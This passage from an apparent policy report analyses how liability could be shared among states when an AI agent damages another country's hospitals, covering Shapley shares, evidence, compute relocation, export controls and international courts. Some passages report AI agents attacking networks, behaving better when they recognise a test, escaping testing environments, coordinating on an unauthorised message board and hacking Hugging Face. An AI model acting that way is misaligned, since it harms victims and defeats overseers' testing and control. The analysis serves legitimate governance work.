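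Spreading the missing share removes this accident. In the last row, A alone takes over C's 300 million of the loss before the warning, because B had no part in that loss. A and B split C's 100 million of the later loss equally. National law has a precedent in the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a 1977 model law for American states. Under the Act, courts reallocate a share that nobody can collect among the other parties, including a claimant who was also at fault, in proportion to their fault. V was not at fault, so it would bear nothing.

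C would still owe the money, but to A and B instead of V. This may encourage C to keep refusing to pay, because two careless governments attract less sympathy than a country with damaged hospitals. But A and B may be better able than V to put pressure on C. If A also refused to pay, V could collect only 300 million from B, and no reallocation should raise that amount.

### The evidence behind the numbers

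A tribunal could easily calculate each state's share if it knew what would have happened had each government been careful, but the records that could show this are scattered across the four states. Data centres in B have the network and usage logs. C's firm has the agent's instructions, its permissions and the record of its actions. A's company has the exact version of the model, and both the company and A's regulator have the test results. V has the damaged systems, but its engineers may have wiped them to get the hospitals running again.

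All the others have reasons to withhold their records. The logs may prove that they owe money, and may also contain trade secrets or other customers' private data. Companies may also delete old logs or retired models, and a dispute between states can take years. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, the EU's AI Act will require those systems' logs to be kept for at least six months. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record the Australian intrusion internally, so six months could be enough time to discover an incident but not to litigate one.

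To judge the effect of A's failure, investigators would want to repair the fault that the test revealed and see whether the agent still attacks. They would need the original model, its settings and a copy of the network as it was at the time. They would also need many runs, because an agent usually chooses its words and actions partly at random. Suppose the original agent did the damage in 80 runs out of 100 and the repaired one in 20. If the repair never made an attack more likely, there is a one-in-four chance (20 of the 80) that the repaired agent would have caused the loss anyway.

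That result would change the shares if a tribunal used expected losses. A's Shapley share would fall from 400 to 300 million dollars, while B's would rise to 112.5 million and C's to 487.5 million. Ferey and Dehez suggest using probabilities in a similar way for asbestos victims, where medical statistics can estimate how much each exposure added to the risk. For AI the estimate would be much rougher, because an agent may recognise that it is in a test and behave better than it did in V.

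The answer also depends on what a careful A would have done. Lando and Schweizer illustrate this with two polluting firms. Each is allowed to emit 10 units, but one emits 15 and the other 25. The harm is the square of the total, or 1,600. If the first firm had kept to its limit, the harm would have been 1,225, so its carelessness added 375. If it had not operated at all, the harm would have been 625, so its activity added 975. V would therefore argue that a careful A would have refused permission, not just demanded a small repair.

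### The agent's own decisions

Between A's approval and the power cuts, the agent made a long series of decisions with no official involved. A might argue that these decisions, not its regulator's mistake, caused the damage. International law has no precise answer. *Heterogeneous Non-State Actors, Incoherent Causal Inquiries and Vague Obligations* (Friškovec, 2026), a summary of a symposium on state responsibility, notes that several contributors focused on how vague the role of causation is.

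National cases suggest that A's argument should fail. In Mrs Webb's case, the doctors' negligence did not end the bank's responsibility, although they were professionals making their own decision. In another English case, from 1948, a decorator left a house unlocked and a thief walked in. The court held the decorator liable because the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out. The purpose of a safety test is to find out whether an agent will make dangerous choices, so the fact that the agent made one does little to excuse ignoring the result. A's argument would also excuse C, because C gave its permission before the agent made its choices. V could then claim only from B, for the damage after the warning.

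Nuno Marques, who researches law and cybersecurity, reaches a similar conclusion about states that use AI in their own cyber operations. Investigators often cannot reconstruct why a system acted as it did, so Marques would ask whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. The same test applies when outsiders interfere with the system. Corrupting a model's training data and feeding it deceptive inputs are known attacks, so a state that failed to guard against them could not call them unforeseeable. Only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the chain of causation. V would have to apply this reasoning by analogy, because A supervised a private company and did not run the agent itself.

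### Presumptions against a state that hides its records

In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice let Britain rely more freely on inferences and circumstantial evidence because Albania alone controlled the waters where the mines lay, which kept Britain from getting direct evidence. V could make the same argument about files held in A. But the Court also drew no conclusion against Britain when it refused to hand over naval orders, citing secrecy.

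American tort law is stricter about dividing a loss. According to Lando and Schweizer, a victim must prove that a defendant's negligence caused some part of the damage. If neither the defendant nor the court can then find evidence for dividing the loss, the law treats the defendant as the cause of all of it. Under this rule, logs that date each failure could save B up to $600 million.

The rule applied to A should ensure that A never gains by withholding the file, as it would if the tribunal divided the loss equally. The tribunal could instead presume that a careful decision would have prevented the whole loss and that A's fault was twice as serious as the others', which would raise A's share from 400 to 550 million dollars. A could still rebut these presumptions by producing the file.

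A should not have to send V a copy of the model, because it could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Neutral experts could run the tests inside A and report only the results. A tribunal should treat an accidental loss of records more leniently than a refusal to produce them, but a government that never required its companies to keep logs should not benefit from their absence. The same standard should apply to V. If V wiped its servers without copying them first, the tribunal should resolve any doubt about the timing of the damage in B's favour.

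## How easily can training, hosting and deployment move to avoid responsibility?

The shares worked out for A, B and C assume that the three companies stay where they are. But a company can move some of its work, and a rule that raises its costs in one country gives it a reason to do so. If the agent had run on servers in a state that no court could reach, V would have had one fewer government to claim from.

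Nobody has yet seen companies move to escape state liability for AI harm, because no such liability exists. The best evidence on how they would react comes from US export rules, which keep the most advanced AI chips out of China.

### What moves and what stays

In April 2025 the United States tightened those rules. By November, Chinese companies were increasingly training their models abroad, according to Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*, which drew on Financial Times reporting. The Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance were using data centres in Southeast Asia. ByteDance later planned to use 36,000 advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia at a cost of $2.5 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). The American think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal between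 China's Tencent and a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 of the same chips. Such rentals are legal under current American law. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years.

Companies can move the computing for training within months when the law gives them a reason. Moving it does not change the Developer state. Moving the company itself, with its researchers, investors and government contracts, would be much harder, though smaller firms manage it more easily. Manus, which builds agents on top of other companies' models, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025.

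Data centres cannot move, and building even the fastest takes more than a few months. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Data centres are also concentrated in a few places. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025. Only 32 countries host data centres powerful enough for advanced AI development, and more than 150 have none, according to the UN telecommunications agency's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*.

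A model is far easier to move to another country than the data centre it runs in. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and can be copied in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the company already keeps a copy in another country, it only has to redirect its customers' requests there. The main obstacle is finding available chips in that country, which is easier for a cloud company with data centres in many countries than for a small firm with one rental contract.

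Deployment is easy to move too. C's firm could set up a subsidiary in another state and sign its contracts from there. A hospital or a bank could not do this so easily, because it needs a local licence and local customers. Deployers whose business is entirely online can move most easily.

The activities that move most easily are also the hardest to see. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites, which hold about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. The release of a leading model is a public event. But satellite images can't show which model a data centre is running, and nobody keeps a list of all the firms that have connected an agent to their systems.

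The ease of restarting an agent in another country affects B's share of the loss. The running case assumed that B could have stopped the agent by cutting it off after V's warning. If there was a one-in-three chance that the agent would have restarted elsewhere immediately, B's failure to cut it off added 200 million dollars to the expected loss instead of 300 million, and B's Shapley share would fall from 100 million to about 67 million. B should have to provide evidence that the agent might have restarted, though. C's firm had no reason to restart it, because it did not want its agent to attack hospitals. B's argument would be stronger if the customer were a criminal.

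### What a host can see

How much a data-centre company knows about a customer depends on what it sells. Some companies rent out only space and electricity to customers who bring their own machines, so they see little beyond the name on the lease and the power consumption. A cloud company rents out the machines too, so it knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and how much data goes to which addresses. A company that runs the model itself and sells access to it can usually read the customer's instructions and the model's answers.

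A cloud company can often tell training from ordinary use, because training keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks. It usually cannot tell a helpful agent from a harmful one by looking at the machines, because customers encrypt their stored data and some chips keep data encrypted from the operator even during processing. The company can learn more from network traffic. If a machine in B tries thousands of addresses in V's hospital network, the company can notice without reading the content. But if the agent logs in with a stolen password, its traffic may look like an ordinary administrator's.

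B's government knows less than its data centres do, but it can require them to watch for suspicious traffic. If reasonable monitoring would have caught the agent after 400 million dollars of damage, B's neglect would account for 500 million of the loss rather than 300 million. By the same formula, B would owe about 167 million. V would need the data centre's logs to prove this.

A government can also require cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks already must to prevent money laundering. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. More than a year later it was still a proposal. In 2025 the department instead published guidance, described in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, that warned providers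 about giving customers access to advanced computing. Guidance encourages companies to ask questions, but it does not require them to keep records that a foreign victim could use later.

Identity checks would help V find C's firm quickly. They would not have revealed the danger, because C's firm was a legitimate business with its regulator's permission. They also work badly against a customer who hides behind a front company.

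*From Compute to Coercion* (Luo, 2026) bases an argument about state responsibility on these powers of cloud companies. Luo argues that national liability law usually applies after the harm, while international law often becomes usable only when an operation is serious enough and a victim can attribute it to a state. Many smaller AI-enabled operations can together put heavy pressure on a country without reaching that point. Luo places the duty of care on the state, which fulfils it by regulating the companies that provide the computing, and does not argue that cloud companies themselves owe a duty under international law.

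How much regulation the state owes would depend on

- how severe and how likely the harm is,
- what the state knows about the risk,
- how much control it has over the infrastructure,
- what means it can reasonably use, and
- how much leverage the provider has over the customer.

In the running case, the factor that changes is B's knowledge. Before V's warning, B knew nothing about the agent, so Luo's approach would require only general rules on identification and record-keeping. After the warning, B knew that hospitals were failing, and it could order a company on its territory to stop the cause, so the approach would require a prompt suspension.

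A small hosting provider has little leverage over a customer that can move elsewhere within an hour. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity have much more, especially if they tell one another which customers they have cut off. Luo's argument therefore works better for a few large providers, and the states that regulate them, than for other countries with data centres.

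### Servers under another state's law

Some governments deliberately give up part of their authority over servers on their territory. Estonia, whose government depends heavily on digital records, wanted to keep a copy of them abroad. It could have put the servers in an ordinary embassy, but it was unclear whether the treaty that protects embassies covers servers. One of the people involved explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia did not want to be the first to test this in court.

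Under the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* (2017), Luxembourg provides Estonia with space in a data centre, which Luxembourg's police and other officials may not enter without Estonia's approval. The equipment is immune from every form of legal process. Luxembourg may not censor or restrict communications from the site, and Estonia may encrypt them. In return, Estonia may not use the site in ways incompatible with the agreement's purpose or with international law. Either state can take a dispute to a tribunal of three arbitrators.

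The Estonian site holds government records, and nothing suggests it will hurt anyone. But suppose C's ministry ran the agent from a similar site in B, under an identically worded agreement. If V could prove a breach, C would be responsible for the damage because the ministry is its organ. It is harder to say whether B would still owe anything.

B would say it had no right to enter. The agreement presumes C's approval in a fire or another emergency that needs immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. It does not require the danger to be in the host country, so V could argue that failing hospitals were such an emergency. B would probably reply that the clause is for fires and floods. V could not take the dispute to arbitration, because only the two parties to the agreement can.

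B could compare a protected data centre to a foreign ship passing through a state's coastal waters, where the coastal state has to give up some of its authority. In its 2001 commentary on preventing cross-border harm, the International Law Commission said that if such a ship causes harm, the flag state has to answer for prevention, not the coastal state. But international law requires a coastal state to let ships pass, whereas nobody required B to sign away its right to enter the data centre.

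The better view is that B's agreement with C cannot reduce what B owes V, because V never consented to it. B should have kept a way to have a dangerous system switched off, and it was careless if it signed the agreement without one. B would then be responsible only for the damage that a sensible emergency clause would have prevented.

Saudi Arabia has proposed offering such arrangements on a commercial scale. In April 2025 it published a draft law on AI hubs, which are data centres, or separate parts of them, where foreign law applies. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) describes three types. A foreign government runs a private hub for its own use, with privileges like those of diplomats. A company runs an extended hub under the law of a foreign state that has an agreement with Saudi Arabia. A Saudi-registered company runs a virtual hub, where each customer's content falls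 under the law of a foreign state.

Saudi Arabia's draft AI hub law partly specifies who is responsible. According to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025), the guest country is fully responsible for operating a private hub. The operator is fully responsible for an extended hub, and the guest country must ensure that the operator complies. In a virtual hub, the customer's content would be under the "exclusive jurisdiction, responsibility and liability" of the designated state's courts and authorities, according to the text quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*.

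If C's firm ran the agent in a virtual hub in B, B might rely on that phrase to refer V to C. That argument should fail, because a state's own law cannot decide what it owes other states. The phrase probably could not bind C either. Pinsent Masons mentions an agreement between governments as a condition for private and extended hubs but not for virtual ones, so the service provider might designate C's law without C's government having agreed.

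The draft has two good features. First, only the law of a state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated can govern a virtual hub, so customers have less choice of law than shipowners have with flags of convenience. A firm could still incorporate a subsidiary to get the law it wanted. Second, Saudi Arabia would keep the right to act if it reasonably considered that the hosting could harm the kingdom "or any other state". That would help V considerably, because Saudi Arabia could not ignore a warning of such harm and then claim that it had lacked the power to act.

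Saudi Arabia had not enacted the law by early 2026 (Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026)). Meanwhile, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has been offering governments "digital embassies". In a press release, G42 compared sovereignty in its scheme to "a flag that travels with a workload". If sovereignty can follow a workload between data centres, any treaty that names the Host state will have to specify whether it means the state whose sovereignty follows the workload or the state where the data centre is located.

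### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, copies can run in any country, so nobody has to move anything abroad to escape the developer's control. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, Kurosaki (2026) makes a similar point about stolen weights, which nobody can recall either. The state hosting a copy could still switch it off. The largest models need expensive chips that few people own, but smaller models run on an ordinary computer.

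A's last real chance to prevent harm is therefore when the company publishes the model. If A's regulator let the company publish a model that had failed a safety test on network attacks, A should not be able to argue in its defence that it could no longer do anything by the time V contacted it.

Governments have been reluctant to control the movement of model weights across borders. In January 2025 the United States created its first export control on the weights of advanced models, though the rule did not cover published weights. The government withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

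### Export rules that stop at remote access

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published its own draft export controls, covering 23 AI technologies, for public comment until 15 November. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that the controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, which let one program send requests to another. Technology already public through open releases would be exempt, and new open releases would get simplified licences. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) adds that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

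Suppose A had this rule. If A's company copied the agent to servers in B, A's officials might have to approve the export, and V could then ask what they had known and why they had agreed. If C's firm instead used the agent through a website, A's officials would have made no export decision, so V would have one fewer document to request.

This gap matters less if the website runs on servers in A, because A is then also the Host state and can switch the agent off, which makes V's claim against A simpler in that respect. The draft restricts open releases least, although they are where A loses the most control. The ministry had reasons for this, since free models have helped Chinese companies win users abroad. But it also said that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including AI that writes malicious software capable of threatening critical infrastructure. An openly released model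 could do that in V as easily as an exported one.

American rules have a similar gap for chips. Selling an advanced chip to a company in China can require a licence, but renting the same chip to that company from a data centre in Malaysia generally does not, because the Commerce Department does not treat cloud services as exports (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the department regulate remote access. The law firm Freshfields wrote that the bill might become law on its own or as part of the annual defence act. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the policy institute IAPS considers the Senate's version too narrow because of how it defines cloud services.

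Neither government designed its rules to compensate foreign victims, but both show how a law that covers physical transfers can fail to apply to a service that produces the same result.

### Which move each position rewards

Each of the five positions makes a different move attractive. The table lists each move with the rule that would most discourage it.

| Position | Move it rewards | Best counter-rule |
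|---|---|---|
| Each state answers for its own lack of care | Releasing or deploying from a state that requires few tests and records | Count every state with a real link |
| Every state at fault owes the whole sum | Basing the activity in a state that no court can reach | Make market access depend on accepting responsibility |
| Every state in the chain pays without proof of fault | Hosting in a state outside the treaty | Make market access depend on accepting responsibility |
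| One state answers for all | Moving whichever activity the treaty names | Count every state with a real link |
| The company pays first | Contracting through a subsidiary with few assets, or in a state with a low cap | Make liability follow the parent company |

The fourth position is the most vulnerable to relocation, because moving one activity can change which state owes the whole 900 million dollars. If the treaty names the Host state, a cloud company can move hosting to another state in minutes. If it names the Deployer state, C's firm may be able to change that state by registering a subsidiary elsewhere. The developer's headquarters is the hardest of the three to move, so A is the safest choice if a treaty must name one state.

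Moving achieves less under the third position. If B were outside the treaty, A and C would each still owe V the full 900 million, but they would lose B's contribution. If the shares would otherwise have been 400 million each for A and C and 100 million for B, A and C would end up paying 450 million each. That gives them a reason to press B to join, or to tell their companies to host elsewhere.

The seabed rules *count every state with a real link*, and can require a mining company to have more than one sponsor. Under the same rule for AI, a company could add states to the chain by moving but could not easily remove any. The rule would need to define a real link, since shipping treaties never defined theirs and the requirement had little effect. The company's home, effective control of the company, the location of the servers that run the model and the deployer's home are all sensible links.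 A state where a foreign company only rented chips to train the model, as ByteDance does in Malaysia, has a weaker link. The training may have ended a year before the damage, and the company renting out the chips could have learned very little about the result.

Chip controls offer a precedent for liability that follows the parent company. The US Commerce Department has issued guidance that aims to stop Chinese companies from buying advanced chips through overseas subsidiaries, according to The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?*. The guidance applies to future purchases, and experts still worry about front companies. Liability based on the parent company would face the same problem, because regulators would have to identify the parent to enforce it.

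The same idea could help with hosts. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, up to the autumn of 2024. American companies operated 18 per cent of them, but these accounted for 48 per cent of the money invested. The figures are rough, because they could not identify any operator for 53 per cent of the projects. A state may regulate its own companies' conduct abroad, so the United States could require those operators to keep records, check customers and cut off a dangerous agent. If B's data centre belonged to an American company, V could send its warning to the United States as well as to B.

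European law already holds some companies responsible for environmental damage in this way. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers* studied 247 AI data-centre projects and attributed 71 per cent of their carbon and water impacts abroad to companies covered by an EU directive on supply chains. Fewer than one in five companies disclosed the emissions of individual projects. A rule can cover the right companies without giving victims the information they need.

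*Market access that depends on accepting responsibility* would give host states something they want, such as chips, only if they join a treaty. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted similar conditions. G42 gives American partners continuous information about American chips in the country, according to the UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships*. That condition protects American technology and doesn't help a hospital in V. But the United States could also require a host to answer foreign warnings within a few hours, keep logs for several years and accept a court's jurisdiction over claims like V's.

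This approach is weak because it depends on who controls the market. The United States can impose conditions on a small host that needs its chips, but the host has little leverage over the United States, which has most of the leading developers and computing capacity. Only a very large market could impose conditions on the United States. The European Union might refuse to let its hospitals and power companies use a model unless the developer's state had accepted liability, but if that state refused, the EU would have to persuade them to manage without one of the best models available. V probably could not impose such a condition alone.

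## Who could decide a dispute among four states?

An international court can hear a claim against a state only if that state has consented, and V is probably too small to make A accept a court's jurisdiction. V could therefore find no court able to judge A, B and C together, even if it had complete logs and a sound calculation of each state's share of responsibility.

### Which states have accepted the Court

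A state can consent to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in three main ways. It can agree to submit a particular dispute, join a treaty that sends disputes to the Court, or file a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has done the same. There is no AI liability treaty, and A is unlikely to agree to submit this dispute, so V would first check whether A has filed a declaration.

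The UN Treaty Collection's *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* listed 74 states with declarations in July 2024, and Iceland filed one in February 2026. China has none, and the United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it over its support for the contras. V therefore could not use this route against either of the countries where most leading developers are based.

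Countries that host data centres differ in whether they have declared that they accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Ireland, the Netherlands, Germany, Britain, Japan, India, Canada, Norway and Sweden all have declarations in force. France has ended its declaration and Brazil's has expired. Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have none.

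Many declarations contain exceptions (texts in the Dutch Treaty Database, *Statute of the International Court of Justice*). Britain, Germany, Japan, India and Canada exclude claims by a state that accepted the Court's jurisdiction less than a year before suing, so V could not accept it after the accident and sue them immediately. Ireland, where American cloud companies have large data centres, has no such rule. Britain also excludes disputes with past and present members of the Commonwealth. India excludes disputes about a treaty unless every party to the treaty takes part in the case, which would make a claim against India under a widely ratified AI treaty almost impossible.

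Governments can also change their declarations. The Marshall Islands sued Britain over its duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament, and the Court dismissed the case in 2016. Four months later Britain changed its declaration, with immediate effect, to exclude such claims unless the other nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty had also consented to the Court's jurisdiction and joined the case. A government with a large AI industry could adopt a similar exclusion for claims about AI.

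V could file a claim against A anyway and invite it to consent. According to the International Court of Justice's *Handbook* (2019), however, the Court has not entered such claims in its list of cases since 1978. France accepted an invitation like this from Djibouti in 2006, but few governments would do so with 900 million dollars at stake.

### When an absent state blocks the case

If B has accepted the Court's jurisdiction but A and C have not, whether V can sue B alone depends on the Monetary Gold principle. Under that principle, the Court will not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the legal responsibility of a state that has not consented to its jurisdiction.

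In 1943 German forces took gold from Rome that belonged to Albania's national bank. After the war France, Britain and the United States had to decide who should receive it. Britain wanted it as part payment of the Corfu Channel award, which Albania had refused to pay. Italy claimed it as compensation because Albania had nationalised the bank, which Italian investors largely owned. Italy sued the three governments, but in 1954 the Court declined to decide its claim because it would first have had to rule on whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania had not consented. Lawyers call this the *Monetary Gold* rule.

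Portugal lost a case under this rule in 1995. Indonesia had invaded East Timor, a Portuguese colony, in 1975, and Australia later signed a treaty with Indonesia to share the oil and gas under the sea between them. Portugal sued only Australia, because Indonesia had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction. By 14 votes to 2, the judges held that they could not judge Australia's conduct without first ruling on whether Indonesia was in East Timor lawfully. Judge Weeramantry dissented, arguing that Australia had its own duties and could not escape them by pointing to Indonesia's.

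Nauru's case against Australia survived the kind of objection that defeated Portugal's. Australia argued that a ruling on the ruined phosphate land would also judge Britain and New Zealand, its partners in governing the island. In 1992 the Court replied that a ruling might affect the two absent states, but that it could decide Australia's responsibility without first deciding theirs. They could ask to join the case, and a judgment would not bind them if they stayed out. The Court used the same reasoning in 2005 to judge Uganda's conduct in the Congo although Rwanda was absent.

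An absent state blocks a case only when the Court would have to judge that state first, no matter how much of the harm that state caused.

### If only B accepts the Court

V's best claim against B passes this test. The Court would need to find that the agent was attacking V from servers in B, that B's officials knew of the attack after the warning, and that they could have stopped it. It would not need to rule on A's regulator or C's. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court held Albania responsible without establishing who had laid the mines.

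| V's claim against B | Must the Court first judge A or C? | Most V could collect |
|---|---|---|
| B ignored the warning | No | 300 million dollars |
| B knowingly helped C's government to break the law | Yes, C | Nothing |
| B shares responsibility with A and C for the whole loss | Yes, both | Nothing |

If C's army had deployed the agent, it would matter how V framed its claim against B. If V argued that B had let C use its territory for an unlawful attack, the Court would have to rule on C's attack and would probably decline to hear the claim. If V argued that B had failed to stop serious harm coming from its territory, the Court could probably hear the claim, because B would have owed that duty whoever was running the agent.

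B would still dispute the amount. Its share under the equal split is 100 million dollars only because A and C were careless too. To reduce the bill from 300 million, the Court would have to find A and C careless without either being there to defend itself. The Court left this problem open in the Nauru case. If it ordered B to pay 300 million, B would have no court in which to recover 200 million from A and C, and V would still be missing 600 million.

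### Shared responsibility before courts built for two

Nollkaemper (2021), in *Unravelling a Paradox of Shared Responsibility*, argues that this difficulty grows as the law improves. Lawyers increasingly accept that several states can be responsible for one harm because their conduct is closely connected, but the closer the connection, the harder it is for a court to judge one state without the others. The court then has to split the dispute into parts, and the state that appears may be held responsible for wrongs that others committed in whole or in part.

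The European Court of Human Rights faced this problem in cases about the CIA's secret detention programme. It held Macedonia and Poland responsible for helping the United States seize and hold terrorism suspects. The United States could not be a defendant because it is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, and American courts dismissed a related claim on procedural grounds. The suspects could recover only from the governments that had helped. V would be in a similar position if A were the United States.

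Those cases also give V some encouragement, since the Court established what American agents had done although their government took no part in the proceedings. V could establish facts in the same way from B's data-centre logs and C's contracts, but it would find A's failed safety test harder to reconstruct.

According to Nollkaemper, courts could improve matters by interpreting *Monetary Gold* narrowly, making it easier for other states to join a case, combining related claims, and being more flexible about evidence concerning absent states. Most of these changes would help V in a case against B, but none would bring in A, because A would still have to consent.

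He also doubts that better procedure would bring only benefits. If governments expect a court to hold them to every shared duty, they may refuse to agree to such duties. That is a risk for AI, where the most important governments have agreed to very little. Nollkaemper adds that the lack of any procedure for recourse casts doubt on whether joint and several liability is part of international law. Judges may be reluctant to order B to pay everything when they know B cannot collect from anyone else.

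### Routes that avoid the Court

**Arbitration** is the most flexible alternative. A, B, C and V could sign one agreement, choose their own judges and let the companies take part, which the International Court of Justice cannot allow. They could cap any payment in advance and have neutral experts examine A's file in private. A might prefer this to years of public argument, but it could also refuse to sign.

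Claims commissions are arbitration on a larger scale, and suit an accident with thousands of victims. The United States and Iran created one in 1981, after the embassy hostage crisis, and it has awarded more than 2.5 billion dollars to American claimants. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council created another, which paid out 52.4 billion dollars, mostly from a levy on Iraq's oil exports. Iran and Iraq could not easily withhold the money, because the United States had frozen Iranian assets and the Council controlled Iraq's oil sales, but V has no comparable hold over A.

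V can take countermeasures without a judge's ruling. This means it may stop performing a duty it owes to a state that has wronged it, to press that state to pay. It might suspend the landing rights of C's airlines, for example. V must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, its measures must be proportionate, and it must end them when C complies. Under Principle 15 of Nollkaemper and colleagues, V may take countermeasures against each state that shares responsibility. The principle does not settle whether V may press each of them for the full loss. The sensible limit is to keep the measures, taken together, proportionate to a single loss of 900 million dollars.

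V takes a risk by acting as its own judge, because suspending A's rights would be illegal if A turned out to have been careful. V also cannot punish B to put pressure on A. A safer option is to take an unfriendly step that no treaty forbids, such as excluding A's models from public contracts, but a small country's contracts may be worth little to A's company.

Such disputes most often end with a payment and no admission of responsibility, as they did for Nauru and for Canada after Cosmos 954. A pending court case can help bring about a settlement. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued the next year under a treaty that gave the Court jurisdiction. In 1996 the United States agreed to a settlement that included $61.8 million for the victims' families, so the Court never ruled on who was responsible.

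The Security Council has the legal power to do far more, but the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto its decisions. After Nicaragua won its case in 1986, the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment. If A were a permanent member, V could expect A to veto a similar resolution.

A majority in the General Assembly can request an advisory opinion without the consent of the states involved or the risk of a veto. The Assembly could ask what governments must do to stop AI agents under their jurisdiction from seriously harming other countries. An answer like the 2025 climate opinion would give V a standard of care to use against A in negotiations, but the Court would not decide whether A had broken that standard or what A owed. The Court can refuse a request that would amount to deciding a dispute between two states without their consent,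 so the question would have to be general.

### The claims nobody brought

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Governments destroyed contaminated food and compensated their own farmers. In Britain, restrictions on sheep at first covered nearly 10,000 farms, and the last ended only in 2012.

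No government brought a claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl, for several reasons. The Soviet Union had not joined the nuclear liability treaties or accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. It was unclear whether customary law required it to pay without proof of fault. Much of the cost came from precautions such as milk bans, and the Soviet Union could argue that these went further than necessary. Governments with their own reactors also had reason to avoid a precedent that could bind them.

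Most of these reasons apply to AI. A and C may not be subject to any court's jurisdiction, V may have shut down healthy systems as a precaution, and any country with AI companies of its own could be the next defendant. Australia's response to the OpenAI agent that entered its health statistics portal fits this pattern, because the steps it reportedly took were all aimed at the company.

Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments had adopted a treaty that requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. They took much longer to improve compensation.

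### Where governments discuss AI incidents in late 2026

Governments began with warnings in the case of AI too. On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France chaired the meeting. The speakers included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and a founder of Hugging Face, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Australia's prime minister disclosed the intrusion the same day.

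The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked the Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for fast and accurate reporting. Shared reporting would help V prove that a danger was known, but neither proposal covers compensation. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the American representative, Michael Kratsios, insisted that international talks must not "drift toward global governance". A government that takes this view is unlikely to accept a court for AI claims.

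Two days later the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using President Trump's term for AI (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

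The channel could matter a great deal if an American agent escaped into Chinese networks. It would not have helped V, which is neither of those countries and was trying to warn a host, not a developer's government.

The United Nations set up two AI bodies in 2025. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments exchange views, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, assesses evidence. In September 2026 the panel described how OpenAI's agents had left their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. V could cite such a finding to show that a regulator should have foreseen what an agent might do, at least once the finding was published.

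None of these bodies can hear V's claim. The Council could investigate the dispute or recommend a settlement, subject to the veto. The panel, the dialogue and the channel have no power to decide what one state owes another.

### How much each position depends on a court

The table applies the five positions to the case where only B accepts a court. For the third and fourth positions, it assumes that states have concluded the treaty but left acceptance of a court optional. For the fifth, it uses the earlier version with 200 million dollars of insurance and an industry fund of up to 300 million.

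| Position | What somebody must decide | V collects (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Each state answers for its own lack of care | Whether each government was careless, and its share | 100 from B |
| Every state at fault owes the whole sum | Whether one government was careless, and what that caused | 300 from B |
| Every state in the chain pays without proof of fault | Whether the agent did the damage and where the companies were | 900 from B |
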